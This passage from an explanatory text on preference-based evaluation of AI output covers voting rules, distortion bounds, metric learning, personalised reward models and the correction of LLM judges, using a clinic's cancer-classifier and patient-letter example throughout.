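- The collective order of two options does not depend on any third option.
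- No single person always decides the outcome.

The Borda count gives up the second condition, which is why adding comparisons with a third letter could reverse the first two.

Many developers replace the answers to each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A letter that beats every other letter by a majority will then come first. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one, so this seemingly routine data cleaning can change whose preferences the metric follows.

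Another approach is to choose at random. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other choice, random or fixed, would beat it on average in a vote. In the example, each letter gets a probability of one third. If one letter beat all the others, it would get a probability of 1. The lottery treats the three people equally, but it gives the clinic a way to pick letters, not a metric for scoring them. Patients may also object to chance deciding how the clinic explains their results.

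### The price of asking each person very little

Even the best rule can make a poor choice when each person answers only a few questions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by the distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best option's average value to the chosen option's. They assume that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and they use β for the difference in Bradley–Terry scores between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0.

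With one answer per person and many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

Maximal lotteries achieve this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count's distortion is strictly worse than the limit, but they prove only that it is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Proven guarantee for Borda |
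|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof uses a small minority who value one option at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values that option at 0 and the others at slightly above 0. With the right group sizes, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the answers don't reveal the minority's strong preference. Such populations may be rare, and the figures are worst cases. The figures also show that more decisive annotators can make the problem worse, because decisive answers reveal less about how strong a preference is.

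In *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha assume that each person answers t questions about m options and never makes a mistake. They treat a person's dislike of an option as the distance between the two, as if people and options were points on a map. In the worst case, the total dislike of the chosen option is at least m/t − 1 times the lowest possible total. With 50 letters and 5 questions per person, that is at least 9 times.

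Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit and consults each person only once. One group of people picks a winner from t + 1 options, and the next group compares that winner with t new ones, until a single option remains. If the clinic has to fix all the questions in advance, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to m²/t instead of m/t. Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become useless when the number of options is enormous, as it is for free text.

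### Whose errors count

A clinic might also want to protect whoever is worst off. Suppose letter A is worth 2 to everyone, while letter B is worth 3 to half the staff and 1 to the other half. Both letters average 2, but a rule called Nash welfare, which multiplies the two halves' values, gives 4 for A and 3 for B. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to apply such a rule, but two can be under certain conditions.

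The rule also needs a common zero point. Adding 3 to all of one person's scores doesn't change that person's answers, but it can change which option has the highest product. Shirali and colleagues therefore use only averages, weighted or unweighted. The clinic could perhaps use "no letter at all" as the zero point, if staff agree on how bad that would be.

| Rule | Best case for it | Main objection |
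|---|---|---|
| Median threshold | No other threshold would beat it in a vote, and exaggeration doesn't pay | Ignores how far away the others are |
| Another quantile | Can protect a minority especially worried about one kind of error | Someone has to pick the quantile |
| Highest average score | Strong preferences count in full | Needs a common scale and rewards exaggeration |
| Borda count (pooled Bradley–Terry) | Finds broadly acceptable options from anonymous answers | Depends on which alternatives people saw |
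| Copeland (majority labels) | An option that beats every other comes first | Narrow and overwhelming majorities count the same |
| Maximal lottery | Handles cycles, with the best worst-case guarantee | Leaves the outcome to chance |
| Nash welfare | Discourages large sacrifices by a few | Needs a common zero point |

More data can make each rule's result more precise, but it can't show which rule is right. Shirali and colleagues call this choice "inherently a social and policy question rather than purely a technical one". They add that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

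At the clinic, the median of the three doctors' thresholds selects classifier B, and the mean selects classifier A. Per 1,000 patients, A misses 25 more cancers than B and raises 70 fewer false alarms. In choosing a rule, the clinic's managers are therefore choosing between harm to those 25 patients and harm to the other 70, none of whom took part in the elicitation. They should choose openly, and preferably before anyone knows which classifier each rule would select. They also need to choose before collecting comparisons of letters, because some rules require several answers from the same person and a record of who gave them.

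## Learning a separate metric for each person or group

The clinic can buy only one classifier, but its letter-writing program could write differently for each patient, and would then need each patient's own metric instead of a compromise. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% the second. A system that always gives the first answer disappoints the same 49% every time, while one that picks answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time.

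How much a separate metric can help depends on why people disagree. The divided staff and the uniformly unsure staff in the previous section both picked letter A 53% of the time. A program given each person's preference would match 93% of the divided staff's choices, but still only 53% of the unsure staff's.

### Each person has an ideal

Learning every patient's metric from scratch would take too many answers. The usual solution is to learn what patients have in common from everyone's answers, and to learn only the differences separately for each patient. One way to do this is the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In this model, each person has an ideal combination of qualities and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A letter can therefore be too long as well as too short, which a linear metric cannot represent.

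A distance metric defines what "closer" means. It is a matrix M that everyone shares, while a person's evaluation metric is minus the squared distance from that person's ideal. If xᵢ and xⱼ list the qualities of two letters and u is a patient's ideal, the patient prefers letter i when

(xᵢ − u)ᵀM(xᵢ − u) < (xⱼ − u)ᵀM(xⱼ − u)

Suppose the clinic measures only length and technical detail, and M weights the squared gap in length by 1 and the squared gap in detail by 4. Letter A has length 2 and detail 3, and letter B has length 5 and detail 2.

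| Patient | Ideal length and detail | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 4, 3 | 2² + 4 × 0² = 4 | 1² + 4 × 1² = 5 | A |
| Noah | 5, 1 | 3² + 4 × 2² = 25 | 0² + 4 × 1² = 4 | B |

If both qualities had a weight of 1, Mia's squared distances would be 4 and 2, and she would choose B. So the clinic needs to know both her ideal and M.

M can also make the best choice of one quality depend on another. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, describe a shopper whose preferred shoe material changes when the price rises from $50 to $200. In the clinic's case, if the two off-diagonal cells of M were −1, a letter 4 units too long would be best with 1 unit more detail than the patient's ideal.

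Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the part that depends only on u. This leaves

(xᵢᵀMxᵢ − xⱼᵀMxⱼ) + v·(xᵢ − xⱼ), where v = −2Mu

The bracket is the same for every patient. For A and B it is 40 − 41 = −1. The other part depends on the patient, and equals 0 for Mia and 22 for Noah. The totals are −1 and 21, and a negative total means A is closer. M and v now appear only in sums, never multiplied together, which makes them much easier to estimate.

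### Learning one person's ideal

Xu and Davenport were the first to learn the ideal and the distance metric together from one person's comparisons. Their method has three steps:

1. Search for M and the letters' squared distances from the ideal at the same time. In each pair, the preferred letter should be closer by at least one unit, and the method penalises any shortfall. A further condition requires the distances to be ones that a single ideal could produce, at least approximately. This condition does not mention the ideal itself, so the problem is convex and standard software can solve it.
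2. Calculate the ideal from M and the distances by least squares.
3. If necessary, hold the ideal fixed, estimate M again, and repeat.

In simulations with five qualities and 100 items, the third step reduced the error in the estimated ideal by up to nearly 60%, but it made little difference with fewer than 40 comparisons or more than 200. Even error-free answers determine M only up to a scale factor, as with the weights of a linear metric.

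A learned ideal can mislead when the recorded features omit something important. Xu and Davenport tested their method on 100 applicants to a PhD programme, forming 3,333 comparisons by assuming that the university preferred fellowship winners to other admitted applicants, and both to rejected ones. The learned ideal score on a quantitative test was 162.5, below the maximum of 170, although the university presumably did not want lower scores. Many rejected applicants had high scores but were weaker in ways that the five recorded features missed. If the clinic does not record an important quality of its letters, it could similarly conclude that a patient dislikes a quality that they like.

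### Spreading the cost over many people

With d qualities, M contains d(d + 1)/2 different numbers and each ideal contains d. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, assume that K people share the same M, so the total number of unknowns is

d(d + 1)/2 + dK

or d + d(d + 1)/(2K) per person. For the clinic's ten qualities, M has 55 unknowns.

| People sharing M | Unknowns in total | Unknowns per person |
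|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 105 | 21 |
| 55 | 605 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10,055 | 10.06 |

If the clinic could learn from each answer exactly how much closer one letter was than the other, it would need at least as many answers as there are unknowns. Canal and colleagues construct a set of questions that needs only that many. The set requires at least 66 different letters, and each person has to answer at least ten questions, no matter how many others take part.

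Real answers show only which letter is closer, and some are wrong. The total number needed for accurate predictions then grows with (d² + dK)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the acceptable excess in the average prediction loss. The table therefore shows how the work of answering is shared, but the clinic would need many times more answers than it lists.

The number of comparisons needed falls further if M has low rank, which means that people respond to only a few combinations of the qualities. With rank r, the total grows with dr + Kr. Suppose 10,000 people judge letters with 100 measured qualities, but only five combinations matter. Each person then needs to make about 5 comparisons rather than about 100, before the factor for noise. The proof requires the number of people to grow with d², although Canal and colleagues expect that growth with d would be enough.

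They also tested the model on a dataset in which 48 people compared every pair of 37 colours. Three numbers described each colour: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. This colour space is designed so that equal distances look equally different to people, but a learned distance metric predicted preferences markedly better than ordinary distance did. The learned metric depended mainly on lightness. Apparently, people can see two colour differences as equally large and still care more about one of them.

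One shared M predicted slightly better than a separate M for each person when there were fewer than 20 comparisons per person, but worse when there were more. Sharing could not help much here, because with three features a separate M adds only six unknowns per person. The result also suggests that people did not weigh the features in exactly the same way.

### Fewer answers than qualities

A language model can describe each letter with thousands of numbers, and no patient will answer thousands of questions. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that the clinic generally cannot learn even the shared M by asking a huge number of patients a few questions each. If each person answers d questions or fewer, every possible M fits the data perfectly, even with infinitely many people and exact answers.

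Suppose Mia has compared only A and B, and the clinic knows that her squared distance to A is smaller by exactly 1. This fits the true M and her ideal of (4, 3), but it also fits a wrong M with equal weights and an ideal of (2.5, 0), which give squared distances of 9.25 and 10.25. A second answer could not rule out the wrong M, because the clinic could adjust both coordinates of her ideal to fit the two answers. Only a third answer could rule it out. Asking other patients two questions each doesn't help, because each patient's ideal adds two unknowns.

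This does not contradict the low-rank result, which assumes that each person's v is restricted in the same way as M. The impossibility result also requires letters in general position, with no special pattern in how they differ. Wang and colleagues show that M is recoverable when many of the items lie in low-dimensional subspaces. The clinic could create such a pattern by writing groups of letters that differ in only one respect:

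1. Each patient sees letters from one group only. If the letters in the group vary in r dimensions, the patient has to answer only r + 1 questions. The patient's ideal may lie outside the group, because some point inside it would produce the same answers.
2. The clinic combines the answers for each group to learn the part of M that applies to it.
3. It then finds the single M that best fits all these parts.

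If each group varies along one line, it reveals one number, so ten qualities require at least 55 groups. The clinic could use ten groups in which one quality varies and 45 in which two qualities rise together.

Wang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. With ten qualities and 80 groups, it recovered M fairly well from as few as two noisy answers per person, given enough people. It also worked when the items lay only roughly along the lines, but not when they were too far from them.

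However, the method recovers only what people have in common. A patient who answers two questions about length has revealed nothing about how much detail they want, so the clinic would need more answers before it could write a letter specifically for them.

### A few shared scoring functions

People's ideals may also have something in common. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) describe each person's ideal as a weighted average of a few prototypes. The system learns the prototypes from everyone, so it only has to learn the weights for a new person. They also warn that many preference datasets hide real differences because annotators had to follow rigid rubrics, so the clinic should not tell patients what makes a good letter if it wants to know how their preferences differ.

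*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea with scoring functions instead of ideals and distances. It learns a few functions that everyone shares, and each person's metric is a weighted average of them. If one function favours short letters and another favours detailed ones, a patient who mostly prefers short letters might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With five functions, a newcomer's metric has only four weights to estimate, because the weights sum to one.

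In designing such a study, the clinic also has to decide how to divide its questions among people. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people. With m people and n answers each, the main part of the bound grows with

√((W/n + B)/m)

where W is the variation in the loss within one person's answers and B is the variation in average loss between people. More answers per person reduce only the part due to W. If W and B are equal, 1,000 answers from 100 people give a bound about 2.3 times as large as 1,000 answers from 1,000 people. The bound favours one answer each, but a single answer is not enough to learn anyone's weights. A sensible study would therefore recruit many people and ask each of them just enough questions to estimate the personal part.

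### Do personal terms improve predictions?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal weights help on real data. They split each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, then measured how much accuracy fell when they set all the deviations to zero. They used two datasets that record who gave each answer: PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 participants from five countries.

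On Community Alignment, the model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model it started from, but the whole gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations didn't help even the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. For new people, a deviation learned from five answers reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and deviations learned from up to 50 answers never beat the population average.

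The method can find strong differences in taste. Eldagla and colleagues simulated people with conflicting tastes, and a single shared metric predicted 52% of their choices while personal metrics predicted 91%. They also added an artificial split to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real datasets may still contain weaker differences, or differences that the underlying language model does not represent in a usable way. Even in the simulations, the method matched only about half of the people to their own tastes.

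Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response, so a model could identify the preferred response without learning anything about preferences. When the error was corrected, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The published accuracy figures for *LoRe* are therefore not evidence that personal metrics work.

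A compromise is to pull each person's estimate towards the group's. *PEBS* (2026) calibrates each annotator's scores this way, and argues that a single reward model can be accurate overall but serve individual annotators badly.

### A set of metrics that splits as people do

All these methods need to know who gave each answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose an alternative for anonymous data. They learn a small set of scoring functions, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any pair of letters, let p be the share of people who prefer A, and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

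average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

over pairs of outputs from the language model. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

Such a set can represent the voting cycle among Ana, Ben and Carl. Three functions, one for each person's ranking, reproduce all three two-to-one splits exactly. Any single function contradicts the majority on at least one pair, so its average squared error is at least 0.22.

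The set can be small even if the population is large. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is always enough. If we pick k people at random and weight their metrics equally, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01. This shows only that a good set exists, since the clinic cannot observe anyone's complete metric. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when all the shares are known.

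They therefore build the set step by step. They train one function on the observed shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust all the weights, and repeat. They tested this with eight functions in each set on four datasets, one of which used preferences from AI models instead of people. On all four, two to four functions had a lower calibration error than any single function that always picks one answer. The improvement levelled off at around six functions.

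This baseline is easy to beat. A function that always picks the majority's answer predicts 100% even where the true share is 60%. Predicting 50% for every pair has a lower squared error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majorities in two of the datasets were 63% and 74%, so two functions with exactly opposite scores and equal weights, which together predict 50% for every pair, would probably also have beaten the baseline. The Bradley–Terry model would be a fairer comparison because it also predicts a share for each pair, using a single set of scores.

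Halpern and colleagues provide separate evidence that the functions differ, since the functions ranked the same outputs differently. But each function doesn't necessarily represent a real group of people, because different populations can produce the same shares for every pair. Suppose half of the patients rank three letters A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Yet nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of the second population does. The clinic can't tell from a calibrated set which of these populations it has.

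The clinic could use the set to show patients several versions of a letter or one merged version, to let each patient choose a version, or to pick one at random according to the weights. Letting patients choose seems best for the clinic, because it requires one decision from each patient instead of dozens of comparisons.

### When separate metrics are worth the cost

Separate metrics are useful only if the system can treat people differently and their differences are stable. The clinic can use the repeat-question test to check for stability before it builds anything. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy as one that doesn't. In their experiments, personal metrics helped more as the number of raters and the amount of disagreement increased.

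The clinic should then test its metrics on answers it did not use to fit them. For each person, it can compare the accuracy of their own metric, the shared metric and the metric of another person chosen at random. In the simulations by Eldagla and colleagues, people's own metrics were about 40 points more accurate than someone else's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. If the clinic also finds no difference, it should use the shared metric.

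Most patients receive few letters and will never answer enough questions to produce a reliable personal metric, though staff who use the program every day might. Letting patients choose between two or three styles is more realistic.

### What people must still decide together

Separate metrics do not resolve a disagreement when everyone has to share one outcome. Even if the clinic knows all three doctors' thresholds exactly, it still has to choose one of the rules from the previous section before it can buy a classifier. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) separates learning preferences from settling disagreements. It first learns a reward model for each potential juror, then applies democratic filtering.

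When one letter goes to everyone, the average squared distance in the ideal-point model is lowest at the average of people's ideals, whatever M is. For Mia and Noah, this is a length of 4.5 and a detail of 2, which leaves both at a squared distance of 4.25. However, the model assumes that the same distance is equally bad for both of them. If Noah would barely notice the difference and Mia would stop reading, the letter should be closer to her ideal. Their choices can't show how bad a given distance is for one compared with the other, for the same reason that the doctors' answers could not put their costs on a common scale.

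Personalised letters also need shared limits. A patient may prefer letters that leave out bad news, but the clinic still has to tell them about a suspicious result. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small, partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. They also note that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer may be safer than one that reflects how opinion is divided. The clinic's managers and patients should agree on what every letter must contain and let personal metrics decide only the rest.

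## Building and testing a metric for open-ended AI output

So far, the clinic has had a list of ten qualities of a letter, and the learner only had to find their weights. Most open-ended output, such as a travel plan or an answer to a worried patient, comes with no such list. The clinic may have only a few dozen letters that staff marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. It then has to use the same few letters both to discover the criteria and to fit their weights, so it can easily end up with a metric that fits those letters only by luck.

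### How AutoMetrics finds criteria

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this work. Its main tool is the language-model judge, a language model instructed to score an output.

1. **Generate.** A language model proposes criteria for the task and turns them into 17 judges. Ten score a single criterion each, five follow a detailed rubric, one works from scored examples, and one has an automatically tuned prompt.
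2. **Retrieve.** The judges join a bank of 48 existing metrics from language research. Each metric has a card describing what it measures, and a search over the cards selects the 30 most relevant.
3. **Regress.** The 30 metrics score the training outputs. A regression fits weights that predict the human feedback, keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, and fits those again. Any generated judge with a negative weight then drops out.
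4. **Report.** The user gets the remaining criteria with their weights and correlations.

Ordinary regression is unreliable with 30 overlapping metrics and perhaps 60 outputs. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares instead, which picks the weights w, as a vector of length 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

Here X contains the metrics' scores, rescaled to the same average and spread, and y contains the human feedback. The solution gives each metric a weight proportional to its own correlation with the feedback.

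Weighting each criterion by its correlation with staff's ratings is stable, but it ignores overlap between criteria. Suppose "clear" and "easy to read" are almost the same criterion, and that they and "accurate" each have a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings. All three get the same weight, so clarity counts twice as much as accuracy. Such a metric may predict ratings well, but its weights don't necessarily show the trade-offs the clinic's staff would make.

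### Five tasks, and no comparisons

Ryan and colleagues measured success by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs a metric puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.38 means 69% of pairs are in the right order. The table compares AutoMetrics with the best alternative, using two models as judges.

| Task | Human feedback | Best alternative, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Best alternative, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
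|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences (SimpEval) | Rating, 1–100 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | Rating, 1–5 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions (EvalGen) | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.193 | 0.334 |
| Code suggestions (RealHumanEval) | Accepted or rejected | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans (CoGym) | Rating, 1–5 | 0.353 | 0.365 | 0.223 | −0.034 |

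None of the feedback consists of pairwise comparisons. Three tasks use ratings and two use yes-or-no signals about single outputs.

The paper reports a gain of up to 33.4% over a single language-model judge, on the product descriptions, but its results don't give that number. With Qwen3-32B, the score on that task rises from 0.272 to 0.382, a gain of 40%. The 33.4% may be a mistake, since 0.334 is AutoMetrics' score on the same task with GPT-4o-mini. The other gains with Qwen3-32B are much smaller, and on travel plans AutoMetrics failed completely with GPT-4o-mini.

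The product description test is also small. Training used 57 of the dataset's 100 examples, leaving at most 43 for testing. With 43 examples, the standard error of τ is roughly 0.1, about as large as the gain. The paper's intervals cover only the variation between five runs, not the uncertainty from having so few test examples.

The evidence that AutoMetrics needs few labels is better. On three of the datasets, Ryan and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 5 to as many as 640, and accuracy stopped improving at about 80. With fewer examples, including the bank of existing metrics could make the results worse. On travel plans, with 37 training examples, τ on the development data was 0.433 with generated judges alone and 0.329 with the full bank. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some existing metrics matched the ratings by chance, so by default AutoMetrics leaves the bank out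 when there are fewer than 80 examples.

### Starting from comparisons

A clinic with comparisons can find criteria in a similar way. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has a language model propose criteria that distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one. The paper argues that this produces sharper criteria than asking what makes an answer good in general. *PReMISE* (2026) extracts 5 to 15 criteria from each pair, scores both answers from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and keeps only the criteria that enough pairs support.

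The clinic can then fit the weights by logistic regression, as it did for its ten measured qualities.

Ratings of each criterion contain more information than a comparison between two answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these ratings imply a comparison, but a comparison doesn't show which criteria either answer met. If staff prefer letter A, the clinic can't tell whether they chose it for its tone or its accuracy. A short written reason for some of the choices would help.

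### When a weighted sum does not fit

AutoMetrics and the logistic regression both add up weighted criteria, so they must give better wording the same value in every letter. But better wording may be worth almost nothing in a letter with the wrong appointment date.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Their method searches all functions with this property and minimises

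prediction error + λ · (distance from the closest linear metric)

A very large λ forces the result to be linear, and λ = 0 removes this constraint. The method tries many values of λ and keeps the one that predicts best on a held-out quarter of the data.

They applied it to 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. Of all the values of λ, the one that makes the model fully linear gave the worst held-out error.

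On hotel reviews, the flexible method reduced prediction error by only 8% to 12% compared with a linear fit. But much of that error is noise that no metric could remove. After Kitch and Shah estimated the noise and subtracted it, the flexible method's error was 54% to 69% lower than the linear fit's. A clinic that wants to understand its staff may gain more from the flexible method than a clinic that only wants to predict their next rating.

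However, the method needs enough data to improve much on a linear fit. In a simulation where only the weakest criterion counted, the linear fit's error was 1.2 times the method's with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000. With 80 labels, I would keep the weighted sum and add a separate pass-or-fail test for serious factual mistakes.

Language models can also combine criteria differently from people. Kitch and Shah fitted the same kind of function to two models' reviews of the same ICLR papers. For the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's overall ratings typically differed from human reviewers' by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama 3.1's by about 2.3. Fitting the combination to human answers is therefore safer than asking a judge model for an overall score.

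### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct a judge's individual answers. They assume that the judge's preference is a distorted version of people's:

Z_judge = β·Z_human + γ·X

Both Z's measure how strongly the judge or a person prefers one answer, in log-odds. The factor β is above 1 if the judge is too confident, and γ measures how much it over- or undervalues some feature X, such as length. The method has three steps:

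1. Find the judge's probability for each possible answer, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking it many times. (Maia Polo and colleagues asked 50 times.)
2. Convert the probabilities into Z_judge.
3. Fit β and γ to the human labels with an ordered logistic regression, which also allows for ties and rating scales.

Suppose a judge is 95% sure that letter B beats letter A. Its Z is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The clinic's labels give β = 2 and γ = −0.5 for each standard deviation of extra length, and B is one standard deviation longer. The corrected value is (2.94 + 0.5)/2 = 1.72, so staff should prefer B about 85% of the time.

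Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 2,780 rated responses and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 20 to 320 human labels for each fit. On both datasets, the corrected probabilities were closer to people's answers than the raw ones, even without any X. But without X, the correction only stretches or shrinks the judge's scores. Predictions made with 85% confidence become right closer to 85% of the time, but the correction can't change which letter ranks higher.

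With X included, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. Researchers more often report the opposite bias. Maia Polo and colleagues think the results differ because they compared single responses, while earlier work compared averages for whole systems. The clinic should therefore estimate the direction of the bias from its own labels. It should also treat γ as descriptive, because length may stand in for something else the model leaves out.

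### How many human reviews are still needed

Often the clinic only wants an average, such as the share of letters that are good enough to send. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the judge as an aid to human review. The judge scores all N letters, people review a random n of them, and the estimate is

(average judge score for all N letters) + (average of human score minus judge score for the n reviewed letters)

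If the judge approves 80% of 2,000 letters, but staff approve 6 percentage points fewer than the judge on the letters they review, the estimate is 74%. If the letters staff review are chosen at random, the estimate is correct on average even if the judge is biased. With a better judge, staff need to review fewer letters.

Let n* be the number of reviews the clinic would need without a judge. Let R² be the squared correlation between the human scores and the judge's scores, after converting the judge's scores into predictions of the human ones. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

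n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Suppose n* is 200, which is enough to estimate a share of 74% to within about 6 points. With R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, the clinic needs 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5 reviews, which rounds up to 65.

| R² | Reviews if the judge scores 400 letters | Reviews if it scores 2,000 | Minimum, however many it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
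| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The minimum number of human judgements is n*(1 − R²), so beyond some point more judging by the judge barely reduces the number needed. The same formula works for comparisons. In an earlier example, detecting a 56% preference between two letter-writing programs took about 730 human judgements. If a judge with an R² of 0.4 compared 10,000 pairs, staff would need to compare about 452.

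The main risk is overestimating R². If the clinic plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, its 65 reviews will give the precision of only about 106 reviews instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a low value. Reviewing more letters of the kinds that the judge predicts badly also reduces the number of reviews needed, but only modestly. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best split takes 94 reviews, compared with about 102 with equal sampling.

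### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check that an LLM judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how this can produce a false finding. Six models scored 860 student essays on four topics. On 30 essays per topic, their average score agreed with two trained raters at κ = 0.66, a level researchers usually call substantial. An ordinary test on the models' scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

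The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. Biases this small barely affect κ, but with hundreds of essays they can look statistically significant. A corrected test, which used the 120 human-scored essays to estimate the bias and its uncertainty, found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent judge has little random noise to hide its bias. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores however high the agreement is. Each system compared should have at least 30 randomly chosen human labels that were not used to tune the judge. The judge isn't worth using if R² is below about 0.2.

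### Agreement with whom?

The correction still assumes that the human labels measure the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the three experts' ratings and 0.04 with the five crowdworkers' ratings.

A better judge would not have closed this gap. As the judge grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, because one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others.

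Experts and crowdworkers rated summaries of the same 100 articles by sixteen systems. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, so they were useless for comparing systems even though they were consistent.

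Before comparing letter-writing programs, the clinic should run the same check on its human ratings. If knowing which program wrote each letter explains no more of the variation in ratings than shuffled program labels would, the clinic can't use those ratings to choose a program. Even if it does explain more, the ratings may not capture what matters. Narayanan's study covers only one dataset. Its experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, so the gap may be due to the procedure as much as to the people.

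### The ceiling set by disagreement

If staff disagree, no metric can predict everyone's answers. Let p be the share of staff who prefer letter A in a given pair. The best prediction is the majority's choice, which matches a randomly chosen staff member's answer with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two randomly chosen staff members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose two people agree on 68% of pairs. If every pair splits 80–20, a perfect metric would be right 80% of the time. If instead 36% of pairs are unanimous and the rest split 50–50, it would be right only 68% of the time. These are the two extremes. In general, with an agreement rate of a, the ceiling is between

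a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

Agreement between people is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, and a metric can exceed it even if the test has no errors. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ratings. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and agreement between pairs of people averaged κ = 0.53. A model judge's agreement with their majority label was higher, at κ = 0.73, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label.

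More answers per pair narrow the range, but the answers that define the majority shouldn't also be used to estimate the ceiling. *TASTE* (2026) collected five designers' votes on each pair of graphic designs. On average, 74.1% of the votes agreed with the majority, which the paper treats as one rater's expected accuracy. But if five people voted at random, an average of 69% of their votes would agree with the majority, because one side always has at least three votes. The ceiling for predicting another designer's vote is probably well below 74%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the ceiling from half of the annotators and testing on the other half.

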